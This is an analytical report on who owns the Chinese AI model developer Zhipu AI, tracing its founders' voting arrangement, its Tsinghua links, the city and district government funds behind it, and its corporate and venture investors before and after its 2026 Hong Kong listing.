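# Who Owns Zhipu AI: Founders, Government Funds and Strategic Investors

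## The company, its Tsinghua origins and the founders' voting control

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Its models are called GLM, and its international brand is Z.ai. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in June 2019. Its 2024 revenue of RMB312.4 million was the highest among China's independent developers of such models. On 8 January 2026 it listed in Hong Kong and raised about HK$4.35 billion. Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised on the deal, called it the first listing of a large AI model developer anywhere. The company's registered English name at the listing was Knowledge Atlas Technology. In June 2026 the board proposed changing it to Z.AI.

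### How to read the share register

Zhipu's listing prospectus, dated 30 December 2025, is the fullest public record of who owned the company just before it listed. It lists every shareholder. For investors with 1% or more, Zhipu also traced the ownership up to a person, a parent company or a government office. But it named a fund's backers only where one of them supplied 30% or more of the money, so a city that put up a quarter of a fund would not appear. For another 28 shareholders, each with less than 1%, Zhipu did little or no tracing.

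Most of the investors are funds, and most of these are limited partnerships. Limited partners supply money to the fund but do not manage it, and a general partner manages it and votes its shares. The general partner may own very little of the fund. In Xinglian Zhaoji, a venture fund that held 2.36% of Zhipu before the listing, the general partner's interest is about 0.002%. The party that votes a fund's shares may therefore not be the one whose money it holds, as is the case for several of Zhipu's investors.

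A chain of ownership that ends at the Chinese state usually ends at a state-assets commission (SASAC), the office through which a national, provincial, city or district government owns its companies and funds. Each level of government has its own commission, so Beijing's and that of Haidian, a district of Beijing, count as separate owners.

Zhipu has H shares, which trade in Hong Kong, and unlisted shares, which are ordinary shares with the same nominal value but trade on no exchange. At the listing, some of the existing holders' shares became H shares and the rest stayed unlisted, which left 51% of the company's shares unlisted.

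The table sorts the holders into blocs. The "after" column counts the shares sold in the listing itself and none of the later issues.

| Bloc | Who is in it | Before listing | After listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' voting group | Five founders and three partnerships | 33.03% | 30.22% |
| Tsinghua-linked holder | Huakong Technology Transfer | 3.86% | 3.53% |
| Government funds | Nine funds with a city or district government as manager or main backer | 16.36% | 14.97% |
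| Provincial and national state money | Two funds of a manager owned by Hunan province; one fund financed by the national social security fund | 3.85% | 3.52% |
| Corporate investors above 1% | Meituan, Ant, Tencent, Saudi Aramco's venture arm, and vehicles linked to Alibaba and Xiaomi | 14.20% | 12.99% |
| Private venture funds above 1% | Legend Capital's main fund, the two Zhiqiao funds, Capital Today, Qiming, Huakong Capital, CAS Star | 17.58% | 16.09% |
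| Holders below 1% | 28 funds and companies | 11.12% | 10.18% |
| Buyers in the listing | Public and institutional investors | – | 8.50% |

How to classify some of these investors is partly a matter of judgement. Legend Capital, a private Chinese venture firm, is the largest outside investor, managing three funds that together hold 6.73% of Zhipu. Only its main fund is in the private row. The second is counted with the government funds because a company owned by the city of Xiamen supplied 70% of its money, and the national social security fund supplied 98% of the money in the third. The private row also includes some public money, since the city of Kunshan put up 30% of one of the two Qiming funds. The state's total is a minimum because the owners of the smallest holders are mostly untraced.

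### The founding and the Tsinghua stake

Eight parties set up the company on 11 June 2019 with a registered capital of RMB10 million. Beijing Lianpai, a holding partnership, took 49.38%. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, took 21.97% in his own name, and his colleague Li Juanzi took 4.00%. Three other founders also took stakes, with Liu Debing and Xu Bin holding 0.80% each and Zhang Peng 0.40%. Two outside investors held the rest: Huakong Technology Transfer had 11.99%, and CAS Star, a venture investor with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had 10.67%.

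In *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026), the Beijing Municipal Government described Zhipu as founded on the research of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, the laboratory that Li leads. Zhipu still works closely with the laboratory. These ties do not in themselves make the university an owner. The founders own their shares personally, and any stake Tsinghua has is held through Huakong Technology Transfer.

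In a case report on another spin-off, the AI infrastructure firm Infinigence, Tsinghua University (2026) listed Huakong Technology Transfer and the university's research office as the two bodies that handled the transfer of the firm's technology. Tsinghua first licensed patents to Infinigence in December 2023, then exchanged the technology for shares in March 2025. Huakong Technology Transfer thus works as an arm of the university's technology-transfer system and very probably belongs to the university, although a role in a transfer does not prove ownership. Zhipu's prospectus calls it an "independent third party", a listing-rules term that means it is independent of Zhipu's directors and controlling shareholders, not that it is independent of Tsinghua.

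Its present stake is about 15.5 million shares, calculated by subtracting every other holder's shares from the total. That was 3.86% of Zhipu before the listing and 3.53% after it. The stake of the holder most closely tied to the university has fallen from about 12% of the company to about 3.5%.

On paper, Tsinghua University also wants only a small stake. *清华大学技术转移实践与探索* (2022), a set of the university's slides on technology transfer, says that in start-ups where the university takes shares, neither it nor its teachers should be the controlling shareholder, the largest single shareholder or the actual controller. Teachers should not, as a rule, serve as executives either, though with permission they may be directors, advisers or chief scientists. The slides were produced three years after Zhipu was founded, so they are weak evidence of what applied in 2019. Still, Zhipu's structure looks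 much like the one they describe. Liu is chairman and Zhang Peng chief executive, while Li is a non-executive director and the veteran AI researcher Zhang Bo is chief scientist. The fit is not perfect, because Tang and Li belong to the group that Zhipu calls its controlling shareholders.

Two more investors with a similar name, Beijing Huakong and Qingdao Huakong, held 2.06% between them before the listing. Both are funds of an investment firm called Huakong Capital. Zhipu traced the general partners of both to one man, Zhang Yang, and found no limited partner with more than 30% in either. That chain of control doesn't lead to Tsinghua, so the table lists both funds as private. A university body could still be among the smaller limited partners, which would give it a share of the profits but no vote.

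### A stake paid for with intellectual property

In January 2022 Zhipu completed what it calls its angel round, in which it issued shares in exchange for intellectual property rather than cash. Beijing Innovation Zhiyuan Technology contributed the intellectual property, appraised at about RMB20.37 million as of March 2021, and received new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged company.

The prospectus does not trace Innovation Zhiyuan's owners, because its stake had fallen below 1% by the time of the listing. The name suggests a link to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute whose Chinese short name is Zhiyuan. Tang Jie led the academy's large-model project, Wudao, in the same period. If the academy owns Innovation Zhiyuan, as seems likely, then the institute exchanged research for equity in Zhipu, whose co-founder Tang had led that research.

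Innovation Zhiyuan, whose owner is unclear, has sold most of its stake. It sold shares to the two Qiming funds in February 2023. In August 2025 it sold slightly under a third of its original holding to an Anhui venture fund for RMB80 million, about four times the appraised value of everything it had contributed to Zhipu. It held 0.23% of the company going into the listing.

### How 0.23% leads a third of the votes

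The founders and Lianpai began with 77% of the company. By the end of 2025, Zhipu had sold new shares to investors in eight rounds for a total of RMB8.36 billion, counting the intellectual property. The last round valued it at RMB24.4 billion. Liu Debing, the chairman, still leads a group with 33.03%, although founders usually lose control after that much dilution and he held just 0.23% in his own name before the listing.

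Lianpai is the oldest part of the arrangement. Liu is its general partner and owns about 92.7% of it. Fellow co-founder Wang Shaolan, Zhang Bo and an early financial investor own the rest. Lianpai held 8.45% of Zhipu before the listing, and Liu votes the whole stake.

In August 2021 Lianpai transferred 12% of the company to two new partnerships, Huihui and Zhideng, through which Zhipu rewards its employees. Huihui has 426 limited partners, all present or former employees. Zhideng has 25, including 16 consultants who work as full-time interns. Liu is the sole general partner of both. Under the partnership agreements, he alone manages them and votes their shares, while the limited partners have only the economic benefit. Before the listing, Huihui held 9.80% of Zhipu and Zhideng 6.75%. Their combined 16.55% was more than the original 12%, despite dilution in between, so Zhipu must have issued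 them more shares.

These holdings and Liu's own 0.23% gave him 25.23% of the votes. On 5 April 2023, Liu, Tang, Li, Xu, Zhang Peng and the three partnerships agreed to act together whenever they use their rights as shareholders, for as long as any of them directly or indirectly holds or controls any shares. Tang's 6.66%, Li's 0.84%, Xu's 0.20% and Zhang Peng's 0.10% brought the group's share of the votes to 33.03%, which fell to 30.22% after the listing.

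Half of this group's votes come from the staff partnerships, so the founders' control depends heavily on shares whose value belongs largely to employees. Counting his personal shares and his portion of each partnership, Liu has an economic interest of about 13.7% in Zhipu but casts 25.2% of the votes. The 0.10% figure for Zhang Peng, the chief executive, understates his financial interest because he also owns a fifth of Huihui, though that stake gives him no additional votes in Zhipu.

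Earlier descriptions gave Tang a larger role in controlling Zhipu. When the company began preparing to list in April 2025, Chang and Li (2025) reported in the Taiwanese technology paper *Digitimes* that it had no single controlling shareholder and that Tang and Liu were its effective controllers. That is compatible with the prospectus, as no one person has close to a majority. But Liu casts about three quarters of the group's votes, and Tang about a fifth.

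With just under 30%, the founders' group is close to a veto over major changes. A Chinese company needs a special resolution to change its articles or issue new kinds of shares, and that requires two thirds of the votes cast. The group can defeat one on its own whenever holders of less than about 89% of the shares take part. To pass an ordinary resolution without allies, it would need turnout below 60%. No other bloc in the table has an agreement like the founders'.

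### Below 30%

Hong Kong's listing rules define a controlling shareholder as a person or group that holds at least 30% of the votes at a general meeting or can choose a majority of the board. The founders' group held 30.22% of the votes, just above the 30% threshold, and stayed above it for less than four weeks.

On 4 February 2026 the banks that had run the listing used their over-allotment option, a right to extra shares when demand is strong. Zhipu issued about 5.6 million more H shares at the offer price of HK$116.20. Its total rose to 445,843,090 shares, of which the group's 133,044,230 were 29.84%. These figures come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026), an announcement of 1 June. (One passage there puts the extra shares at 5,623,900, but the share totals imply 5,612,900.)

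In the same announcement, Zhipu still called the eight parties its "Controlling Shareholders Group". It based the label on the 2023 agreement, because Hong Kong securities law treats each party to that agreement as having an interest in the others' shares. Zhipu did not discuss the 30% threshold or invoke the board test, which might justify the label. The fall from 30.22% to 29.84% changes little in practice, except that Hong Kong's takeover code normally requires a group that returns to 30% to offer to buy out all other shareholders. Regaining the lost fraction could therefore be very expensive.

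The share has only fallen since then. In July 2026 Zhipu raised about HK$31.41 billion by placing new H shares with investors, according to Conventus Law, a legal news site. That was seven times the proceeds of its listing. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) gives 13 July as the completion date. Zhipu issued the shares under a general mandate, a standing permission from shareholders to issue new shares. Hong Kong's rules cap such a mandate at 20% of the shares in issue, here some 89 million, so the buyers must have paid at least HK$352 a share, three times the January price. In September Zhipu made another placement and issued convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares.

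The group presumably still holds the same number of shares, since its members may not yet sell, so its percentage falls only as the company issues new ones. If the July placement had used up the entire mandate, the group's share would have fallen to 24.9%. A mandate normally runs until the next annual meeting and also covers convertible bonds, so this floor holds for the September issues too, unless shareholders approved those separately. The group's present share is therefore between 24.9% and 29.8%, which is below the 30% threshold and still several times the stake of the largest outside investor.

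A second listing would reduce the group's share further. In June the board proposed issuing new shares on the Sci-Tech Board, the Shanghai exchange's market for technology companies, equal to between 2% and 8% of the enlarged company. Zhipu wants to raise up to RMB15 billion, mainly to train models. Based on the 1 June share count, the group would have 29.25% after the smallest issue and 27.45% after the largest. The July and September shares lower both figures. All the unlisted shares would become Shanghai-listed shares, so the founders could eventually sell holdings that now have no market.

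### The lock-up

Chinese law bars everyone who held shares before the listing from selling for 12 months after it. Hong Kong's rules also restrict the founders' group for 12 months and Legend Capital and Meituan for six, but the national rule covers all of them for the full year. Only 11.7 million shares, 2.7% of the company, could be traded on the first day. The other shares sold in the listing had gone to cornerstone investors, who agree in advance to buy shares and to hold them for a set period.

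When the ban ends in January 2027, pre-IPO investors and the staff partnerships will be able to sell some 178 million H shares, about 15 times the number that could trade on the first day. The founders' group has only 10 million of these, all in Huihui and Zhideng. Its other 123 million shares are unlisted and will not trade publicly until the Shanghai listing goes through and a new lock-up under mainland rules has ended.

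## The government funds, city by city

City and district government funds first bought shares in Zhipu in November 2024, more than five years after the company's founding. By the end of May 2025, nine such funds had invested RMB3.9 billion and held about a sixth of the company.

| Fund | Government behind it | Round completed | Paid (RMB million) | Stake before listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haihe Fuxin Youda | Wuqing district, Tianjin | December 2024 | 950 | 3.90% |
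| Zhongguancun Science City | Haidian district, Beijing | December 2024 | 500 | 2.05% |
| Zhihui Linghang | Pudong New District, Shanghai | May 2025 | 500 | 2.05% |
| Zhuhai Huafa | Zhuhai city | May 2025 | 500 | 2.05% |
| AI Fund | Beijing city | November 2024, May 2025 | 400 | 1.98% |
| Hangzhou Chengtou | Hangzhou city | May 2025 | 350 | 1.44% |
| Daxing Industrial Fund | Daxing district, Beijing | December 2024 | 300 | 1.23% |
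| High-tech Orinno | Chengdu High-tech Zone | May 2025 | 300 | 1.23% |
| Shangcheng Linghang | Shangcheng district, Hangzhou | May 2025 | 100 | 0.41% |
| Total | | | 3,900 | 16.33% |

These nine funds differ by one from those in the government row of the table of blocs. That row leaves out Shangcheng's fund, which the table groups with the holders below 1%, and includes a small Legend Capital fund with money from Xiamen, which is part of a wider count below. The two totals differ by 0.03 percentage points.

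Four of the sums are share counts multiplied by the last round's price of RMB60.52 a share. The two Hangzhou funds' holdings come to exactly RMB350 million and RMB100 million, and the Chengdu fund's to exactly RMB300 million. The shares that the AI Fund added to its 2024 purchase come to RMB200 million. Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025), reposted by the site Global Neighbours, gives matching figures for Chengdu, Zhuhai and the AI Fund. The Hangzhou sums are based only on the calculation, though the round numbers make a mismatch unlikely.

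### Beijing's three funds

Haidian, the university district where Zhipu has its offices, has a fund owned entirely by two companies under the district's state-assets commission. One manages the fund and owns 1%, and the other supplied the remaining 99%. The fund in Daxing, on the southern edge of Beijing, is also entirely government-owned. Its manager supplied 0.1%, and the other 99.9% came from a district "guidance fund", a pool of government money that invests through other funds.

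The city's AI Fund was the first of the nine to invest. It paid RMB43.00 a share in November 2024 and RMB60.52 in the last round. The AI Fund got 99% of its money from a municipal guidance fund, and its two general partners hold 0.5% each. The city's state-assets commission controls one partner, and the other belongs to Qiming, the private venture firm whose own two funds held 2.49% of Zhipu. Qiming therefore has at least some say over 4.5% of the company, although the partners' equal stakes do not show which of them decides how the AI Fund votes.

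### Tianjin, the largest and least noticed

Tianjin's Haihe fund put nearly twice as much into Zhipu as any other state investor, but neither Caixin nor Chang and Li mentioned Tianjin when they listed these investors. One reason for the omission may be that a private firm runs the fund. Wei Lidong controls the general partner, which owns 0.2% of the fund.

Two companies under the state-assets commission of Wuqing, a suburban district between central Tianjin and Beijing, supplied 66.4% of the RMB950 million, or about RMB631 million. Wuqing therefore probably put more into Zhipu than the city of Beijing did through its AI Fund. Three other limited partners, which Zhipu did not name, supplied the rest. Haihe is also the name of Tianjin's city-level industry fund, so some of the rest may be public money too.

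### Shanghai, Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu

Shanghai's money is also privately managed, through a fund called Zhihui Linghang. Zhang Tao controls its general partner, which owns 0.2% of the fund. Two bodies under Pudong's state-assets commission supplied the other 99.8%. Wuqing and Pudong thus supplied most of the money in the privately managed funds that held 5.9% of Zhipu.

In Hangzhou, the city's urban construction group supplied 99.98% of the larger fund, and a company under the city's state-assets commission manages it. The Shangcheng fund is below the 1% threshold, so Zhipu did not trace its owners. The evidence linking it to Shangcheng district is its name and a Caixin report that listed the district's state-owned capital company among the investors of March 2025.

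Zhuhai's fund, whose main backer is the city-owned conglomerate Huafa Group, agreed to lend RMB100 million in January 2025 and RMB400 million in March, in loans that would convert into shares. They converted on 29 May at the same price other buyers paid in the last round. Chengdu's fund is the most directly government-controlled of the nine. The finance and state-assets bureau of the city's High-tech Zone controls the fund's manager and its two main backers, and holds another 5% itself.

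### Nearly half the money for a sixth of the shares

The nine funds supplied 47% of the RMB8.36 billion that Zhipu raised before the listing, but they held only 16.3% of the company just before it and 14.9% afterwards, mainly because they bought late. They supplied RMB3.7 billion of the RMB4.38 billion raised in the last round before the listing, but only RMB200 million of the almost RMB4.0 billion raised in earlier rounds.

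By then the shares were expensive. The first cash investors had paid RMB6.65 a share in 2021, adjusted for a later share split. The nine funds paid an average of RMB59.3, while everyone else who bought new shares for cash paid an average of RMB26.4. In 2023 Meituan paid RMB300 million for its 4.27% stake, less than a third of what the Haihe fund paid for 3.90%.

In August 2025, three months after the round closed at RMB60.52 a share, several existing holders sold shares to new investors, mostly for RMB47 to RMB50. Old shares often sell at a discount because they carry weaker rights, so the lower prices do not prove that the governments overpaid, but they suggest that the governments did not get a bargain.

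Zhipu needed the governments' money because it lost RMB2.96 billion in 2024. At that rate, the RMB677 million that other investors put into the last round would have covered about three months of losses. Half of the governments' money, RMB1.95 billion, came after January 2025, when the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, restricting its access to American technology.

The funds that bought in the last round have since gained on paper. The listing's offer price was 74% above what they had paid. On 17 June 2026 the shares closed at HK$1,660, according to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026), a report on the planned Shanghai listing. At that price, about 25 times the last-round price, the nine funds' 65.8 million shares would have been worth some HK$109 billion. The lock-up barred the funds from selling any of them, and only 24.6 million are H shares.

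### Three ways to count the state's stake

Any figure for the state's share of Zhipu depends on whether one classifies funds by who supplied their capital or by who manages them, and on which levels of government one includes.

| What the count includes | Before listing | After listing |
|---|---|---|
| Only funds with a state-controlled manager | 12.6% | 11.5% |
| The nine city and district funds | 16.3% | 14.9% |
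| The nine, plus three funds with provincial, national or Xiamen links | 20.5% | 18.7% |

The lowest count leaves out the Tianjin and Pudong funds because their managers are private. It includes Beijing's AI Fund, despite Qiming's role, and rests on the assumption that Shangcheng district runs its own fund. It also adds two funds of Fortune Capital, a Shenzhen venture firm ultimately owned by Hunan province's office for state-owned cultural assets.

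The widest count adds three holders to the nine. Two are Legend Capital funds, which have state money and a private manager. One (1.66%) has money from the national social security fund, China's pension reserve, and the other, Junlian Jinfan (0.44%), has money from Xiamen. The third is Fortune Capital's larger fund, Dachen Chuanghong (2.04%). The province controls its manager, but 49 limited partners supplied nearly all the money, and none has more than 30%. Most of that money could be private, so the case for including Dachen is the weakest of the three.

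Some other holdings could also be counted as government money. Tsinghua is a state university, so adding Huakong Technology Transfer's 3.86% would bring the widest count to 24.3%. Several small holders that Zhipu did not trace have names that suggest links to state groups, such as a Hubei telecoms fund with 0.52% and a China Merchants fund with 0.25%. The city of Kunshan's money in a Qiming fund amounts to another 0.3% of Zhipu. Counting only the governments' known share of the money in each of the nine funds, and treating Shangcheng's as wholly public, would instead lower the 16.3% figure to about 15%, mostly because a third of the Haihe fund's money comes from unnamed investors.

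Public money clearly dominates each of the nine funds, so their combined stake is the most useful measure of what governments put at risk. That stake has fallen slightly since the listing, to 14.8% based on Knowledge Atlas Technology's June 2026 share count. It would fall to 12.3% if Zhipu then used its whole mandate to issue new shares and the funds bought none.

### What the cities get in return

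Chinese local governments compete to attract promising companies, partly by buying shares in them. In return, a city may hope for a local subsidiary, which would bring jobs and taxes, or for a customer for a local computing centre. The investments in Zhipu look like part of this competition, although the evidence is stronger for some cities than for others.

Chengdu aimed to create the first major AI model in Sichuan, its province, according to Global Neighbours' repost. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms* describes a "Model Power Community" in Shanghai led by Zhangjiang Group, a Pudong state company that runs a technology park. Zhipu joined the community in March 2025, two months before the Pudong fund's round closed, and offers its models there through a local platform. A Zhangjiang Group subsidiary supplied a fifth of the fund's money.

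Hangzhou is an investor in Zhipu and now also invests alongside it. Eastmoney's *智谱、杭州国资等成立智能创投合伙企业* (2026) reported in October 2026 that a Zhipu subsidiary in Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province, had set up a RMB1 billion venture fund with partners including Hangzhou Shangcheng Linghang Venture Capital. That partner has the same name as the Shangcheng district fund that invested in Zhipu and may well be the same investor. The new fund can invest only in unlisted companies, so the district seems to want Zhipu's help in finding and financing other start-ups.

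Zhipu was already based in Beijing, so the city's governments had more reason to keep it than to attract it. Prestige also matters to the city. In March 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presented the Hong Kong listing as proof that the city is at the front of the global race in large models.

The computing-centre motive is mostly inference. Zhipu spent RMB2.2 billion on research and development in 2024, seven times its revenue, and relies heavily on computing infrastructure that others own. It would have had good reason to accept an offer of local computing capacity, but this does not show that any of these cities made one.

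Before the listing, Zhipu had wholly owned subsidiaries named after Tianjin, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Chengdu, and two named after Zhuhai. These cover every city outside Beijing that has one of the nine funds. But Zhipu also had subsidiaries named after Nanjing, Shenzhen and Huangshi, which have no such fund, so a local subsidiary does not by itself indicate that Zhipu made a deal with a local investor.

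On 25 October 2024, Zhipu set up Tianjin Knowledge Atlas, one of only two subsidiaries it described as contributing materially to its results. The company's registered capital was RMB950 million, exactly the sum that the Haihe fund invested in the round completed that December. The figure is unusual enough that a coincidence seems unlikely. The simplest explanation is that Zhipu agreed to put the fund's money into a company in Tianjin.

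The other material subsidiary, Beijing Knowledge Xingyao, has registered capital of RMB300 million, the same amount Daxing invested. Zhipu set it up in September 2024, three months before Daxing's round closed. This match is weaker because the subsidiary's name indicates only that it is in Beijing, not specifically in Daxing, and because RMB300 million is a common round number (Chengdu's fund invested the same amount). Still, two matches within a few months make a pattern more plausible than one alone.

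Neither match proves that a contract tied the investment to the subsidiary. Registered capital is the amount a parent company has pledged to put in, and Chinese law generally allows up to five years to pay it. A matching figure therefore does not show that the cash reached Tianjin or Daxing, let alone that Zhipu hired staff or trained models there.

### Announced money and recorded money

Press figures for Zhipu's funding often exceed those in the prospectus. On 2 July 2025 Zhipu announced RMB1 billion from two Shanghai state investors, Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group, Caixin reported. The prospectus lists only one Pudong fund, which invested RMB500 million. Zhipu issued no more shares between that round and the listing, so the other RMB500 million cannot have been used to buy new shares in that period. It may have been promised for later or meant for joint projects, such as the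 programme for start-ups building AI agents that Zhipu announced at the same event.

Hangzhou's contribution is less clear. According to Caixin, Zhipu raised more than RMB1 billion in March 2025 from investors "such as" two Hangzhou state companies. The two Hangzhou funds account for only RMB450 million, but "such as" suggests that other investors may have provided the rest.

The totals differ even more. Chang and Li put the money raised by April 2025 at over RMB16 billion, and Caixin reported over RMB10 billion in July, while the prospectus gives RMB8.36 billion. Some of the gap could come from counting announced commitments, or sales of existing shares, from which the company receives no money. The prospectus is the better source for what investors actually paid Zhipu for shares, because its sums agree with the share counts in each round.

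### State buyers in the listing itself

Some state investors bought more shares when Zhipu went public. Eleven cornerstone investors bought more than HK$2.98 billion of shares in the offering, according to Linklaters. That was about 25.7 million shares, or 5.8% of the company.

One of them, JSC International Investment Fund SPC, counts Beijing's AI Fund and the third phase of the Zhongguancun Science City fund among its main state backers, according to Luo Yidan's *Beijing News* article *解禁日临近，智谱获近七成基石投资者表态长期持有* (2026). The second phase of the Zhongguancun fund is Haidian's fund in the table above. Two other Beijing funds, one for green energy and one for the information industry, also back JSC. Beijing's AI Fund has thus invested in Zhipu both directly and through JSC, which paid about 1.7 times the last-round price.

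JSC and several other cornerstone investors said in July 2026, just before their lock-up ended, that they intended to keep their shares. The group held nearly 70% of the cornerstone shares, or about 4% of Zhipu at the listing, so JSC's own stake must have been smaller. Adding the whole 4% to the nine funds' 14.9% would give only about 19%. JSC stated only an intention, and it has been free to sell since the lock-up ended.

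## The stakes of Alibaba, Ant, Tencent, Meituan, Xiaomi and Aramco

Six corporate investors held 14.2% of Zhipu before the listing and 13.0% after it, about two percentage points less than the nine government funds. The corporate investors paid RMB1.5 billion for new shares, well under half of what the government funds paid, mainly because they bought earlier.

| Investor usually named | Vehicle on the register | When it bought | Paid for new shares (RMB million) | Before listing | After listing |
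|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | Tianjin Sankuai | July 2023 | 300 | 4.27% | 3.91% |
| Ant | Shanghai Yunya, Shanghai Feiya | October 2023 to November 2024 | 600 | 3.99% | 3.65% |
| Tencent | Guangxi Tencent Venture Capital | August 2024 | 200 | 1.73% | 1.58% |
| Alibaba | Duoxiang Network | October 2023 to August 2024 | 50 | 1.68% | 1.54% |
| Xiaomi | Beijing Shunying | August 2024 | 150 | 1.29% | 1.18% |
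| Saudi Aramco | P7 China Holdings (Prosperity7) | November 2024 | 213 | 1.23% | 1.13% |
| Total | | | 1,513 | 14.20% | 12.99% |

The first column uses the investor names given in the press. Caproasia, a financial news site, lists Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi among Zhipu's investors, and counts Saudi Aramco and its venture arm separately. The register is less straightforward, and the investor usually called Xiaomi is probably misnamed.

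### Meituan's shrinking share

Meituan, China's largest food-delivery company, paid RMB300 million in July 2023 for just over 10% of Zhipu. Its subsidiary Tianjin Sankuai has held the same 17.2 million shares (adjusted for a later share split) since then, but its percentage of the company has fallen by more than half.

| Date | Zhipu's total shares (million) | Meituan's stake |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 165 | 10.4% |
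| June 2024 | 208 | 8.26% |
| August 2024 | 251 | 6.9% |
| November 2024 | 311 | 5.5% |
| December 2024 | 362 | 4.8% |
| May 2025 | 403 | 4.27% |
| January 2026 (listing) | 440 | 3.91% |

Some of the share totals are calculated from each funding round's valuation and share price. Between June 2024 and May 2025, Zhipu issued about 194 million shares. Investors bought about 147 million, and most of the rest seem to have gone to the staff partnerships. About a quarter of Meituan's dilution in that year therefore came from shares not sold to outside investors.

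Meituan could probably have limited the fall in its stake, because the pre-IPO investors had a right to subscribe for new shares, but it bought none. Its shares were still worth RMB1.04 billion at the last round's price, about three and a half times what it had paid.

Meituan's stake also helped Zhipu qualify to list in Hong Kong. The listing rules for young technology companies require backing from experienced investors who invested at least a year before the application. Zhipu relied on two, Legend Capital and Meituan. Each held more than 3%, and together they held 11.0%, above the required 10%. Ant's stake was almost as large as Meituan's by the time of the application, but it had been only about 2.4% a year earlier.

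### Why executives own the shares on paper

Tencent's vehicle has Tencent in its name, but its ownership traces through two holding companies to two partnerships with the same general partner, not to the listed company. Ma Huateng, Tencent's co-founder, chairman and chief executive, owns 80% of that general partner, and Xu Chenye, another co-founder, owns the other 20%. Xu and Lu Shan, a senior Tencent executive, are limited partners in both partnerships.

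The ownership chain above Duoxiang Network is similar, with four people holding 25% each at the top: Zheng Junfang, Wu Zeming, Jiang Fang and Shao Xiaofeng. Wu has been Alibaba's chief technology officer, Jiang its head of personnel, and Zheng and Shao have each been its chief risk officer. Zhipu, though, calls the four independent third parties and does not mention Alibaba in describing Duoxiang Network.

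This arrangement is common among Chinese internet groups. The listed parents of Alibaba and Tencent are Cayman Islands companies, so Chinese law treats them as foreign, and it bars or limits foreign ownership in many internet businesses. To get around this, a group has trusted executives or founders own a mainland company on paper and sign contracts that give the group control of the company and its profits. Lawyers call such a company a variable interest entity. The group owns no shares in it, so it depends on the contracts being enforceable.

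Zhipu does not describe any such contracts for Duoxiang or the Tencent vehicle. Without them, Ma would personally control 1.73% of Zhipu, and four Alibaba executives would have made a sizeable private investment together, both of which are unlikely.

The law did not require either group to invest in Zhipu this way. Foreigners may own up to half of a company that, like Zhipu, offers internet services through apps and websites, and Meituan, another Cayman company, invested through an ordinary subsidiary. The two groups probably chose this structure for convenience, because a group that already has a domestic investment company can use it repeatedly, including for deals in businesses closed to foreigners.

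### Ant and Alibaba bought in halves

The best evidence that Duoxiang belongs with Alibaba, apart from its owners' jobs, is how it acquired its shares. In October 2023 Shanghai Yunya, a vehicle of the payments company Ant Group, bought some of CAS Star's shares in Zhipu and passed exactly half of them to Duoxiang the same month. Yunya bought new shares for RMB150 million in November and passed exactly half of those to Duoxiang in December. In August 2024 Yunya and Duoxiang each bought RMB50 million of new shares.

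By then each had acquired and kept an identical number of shares, 6.78 million. Two unrelated investors would be unlikely to match exactly by chance, so this looks like a joint investment that Ant arranged and split with its affiliate. Zhipu did not disclose the transfer prices. If Ant transferred the new shares at cost, Duoxiang paid RMB125 million for about three quarters of its stake.

After that, only Ant kept buying. In November 2024 its second vehicle, Shanghai Feiya, paid RMB400 million for new shares. Feiya belongs to a Cayman fund that Ant manages. Yunya had moved some of its shares to Feiya in August.

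Alibaba owns about a third of Ant but does not control it. Before the listing, its indirect interest through Ant was about 1.3% of Zhipu, which together with Duoxiang's 1.68% gave Alibaba an economic interest of about 3%. Ant and Duoxiang had a combined 5.7%, more than Meituan and not far below Legend Capital, but Zhipu disclosed no agreement between them to vote together.

### Is the Xiaomi stake Xiaomi's?

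The Zhipu stake that the press attributes to Xiaomi probably isn't Xiaomi's, or is at most partly so. The fund that holds it, Beijing Shunying, paid RMB150 million in August 2024. Its general partner traces back to a company owned by Lei Jun, Cheng Tian and two others. Lei founded and runs Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, but he also co-founded Shunwei Capital, a separate venture firm where Cheng is a partner. The fund's name and the people behind it both suggest a link to Shunwei.

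Xiaomi may still have money in the fund. Two limited partners each supplied a third of the fund's money, and one is called Shunmi, which could be a blend of Shunwei and Xiaomi (the *mi* is the same Chinese character). Zhipu did not trace Shunmi's owners. Even if all of Shunmi's money came from Xiaomi, that would be only 0.43% of Zhipu, and Shunwei would still cast the votes, so it is safer to describe the investor as Lei Jun's venture firm.

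### Prosperity7 and the Saudi link

The Saudi stake is the smallest of the six and the easiest to trace. The oil company Saudi Aramco holds it through P7 China Holdings, a Guernsey-registered company wholly owned by Aramco's venture-capital arm, Aramco Ventures, which invests under the name Prosperity7. The Saudi state and its sovereign wealth fund own nearly all of Aramco.

The Saudi investor Prosperity7 put RMB213 million (about $30 million) into a funding round that Zhipu completed in November 2024, according to the prospectus. The whole round raised RMB1.36 billion, or under $200 million. The Financial Times had reported in May 2024 that Prosperity7 was joining a round of about $400 million that valued Zhipu at about $3 billion. The $400 million figure may have covered both this round and the previous one, which together raised about $360 million.

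The reported valuation is harder to match. Prosperity7's purchase valued Zhipu at RMB13.4 billion, or about $1.9 billion. Zhipu's valuation came close to $3 billion only in its last round before the listing. Prosperity7 paid RMB43.00 a share, the same as Ant and Beijing's AI Fund in that earlier round, so it seems to have received no special price.

The investment drew attention because the Gulf states were trying to work with both sides of the AI race. Saudi Arabia wanted advanced American chips, which it needed Washington's permission to buy, and American officials worried that the technology might reach China through the Gulf. Bloomberg had already reported in 2023 that the US government made Prosperity7 sell its stake in Rain AI, an American chip start-up backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman. The US added Zhipu to the Entity List two months after Prosperity7's round closed, but the list does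 not restrict share ownership, so Prosperity7 could keep its stake.

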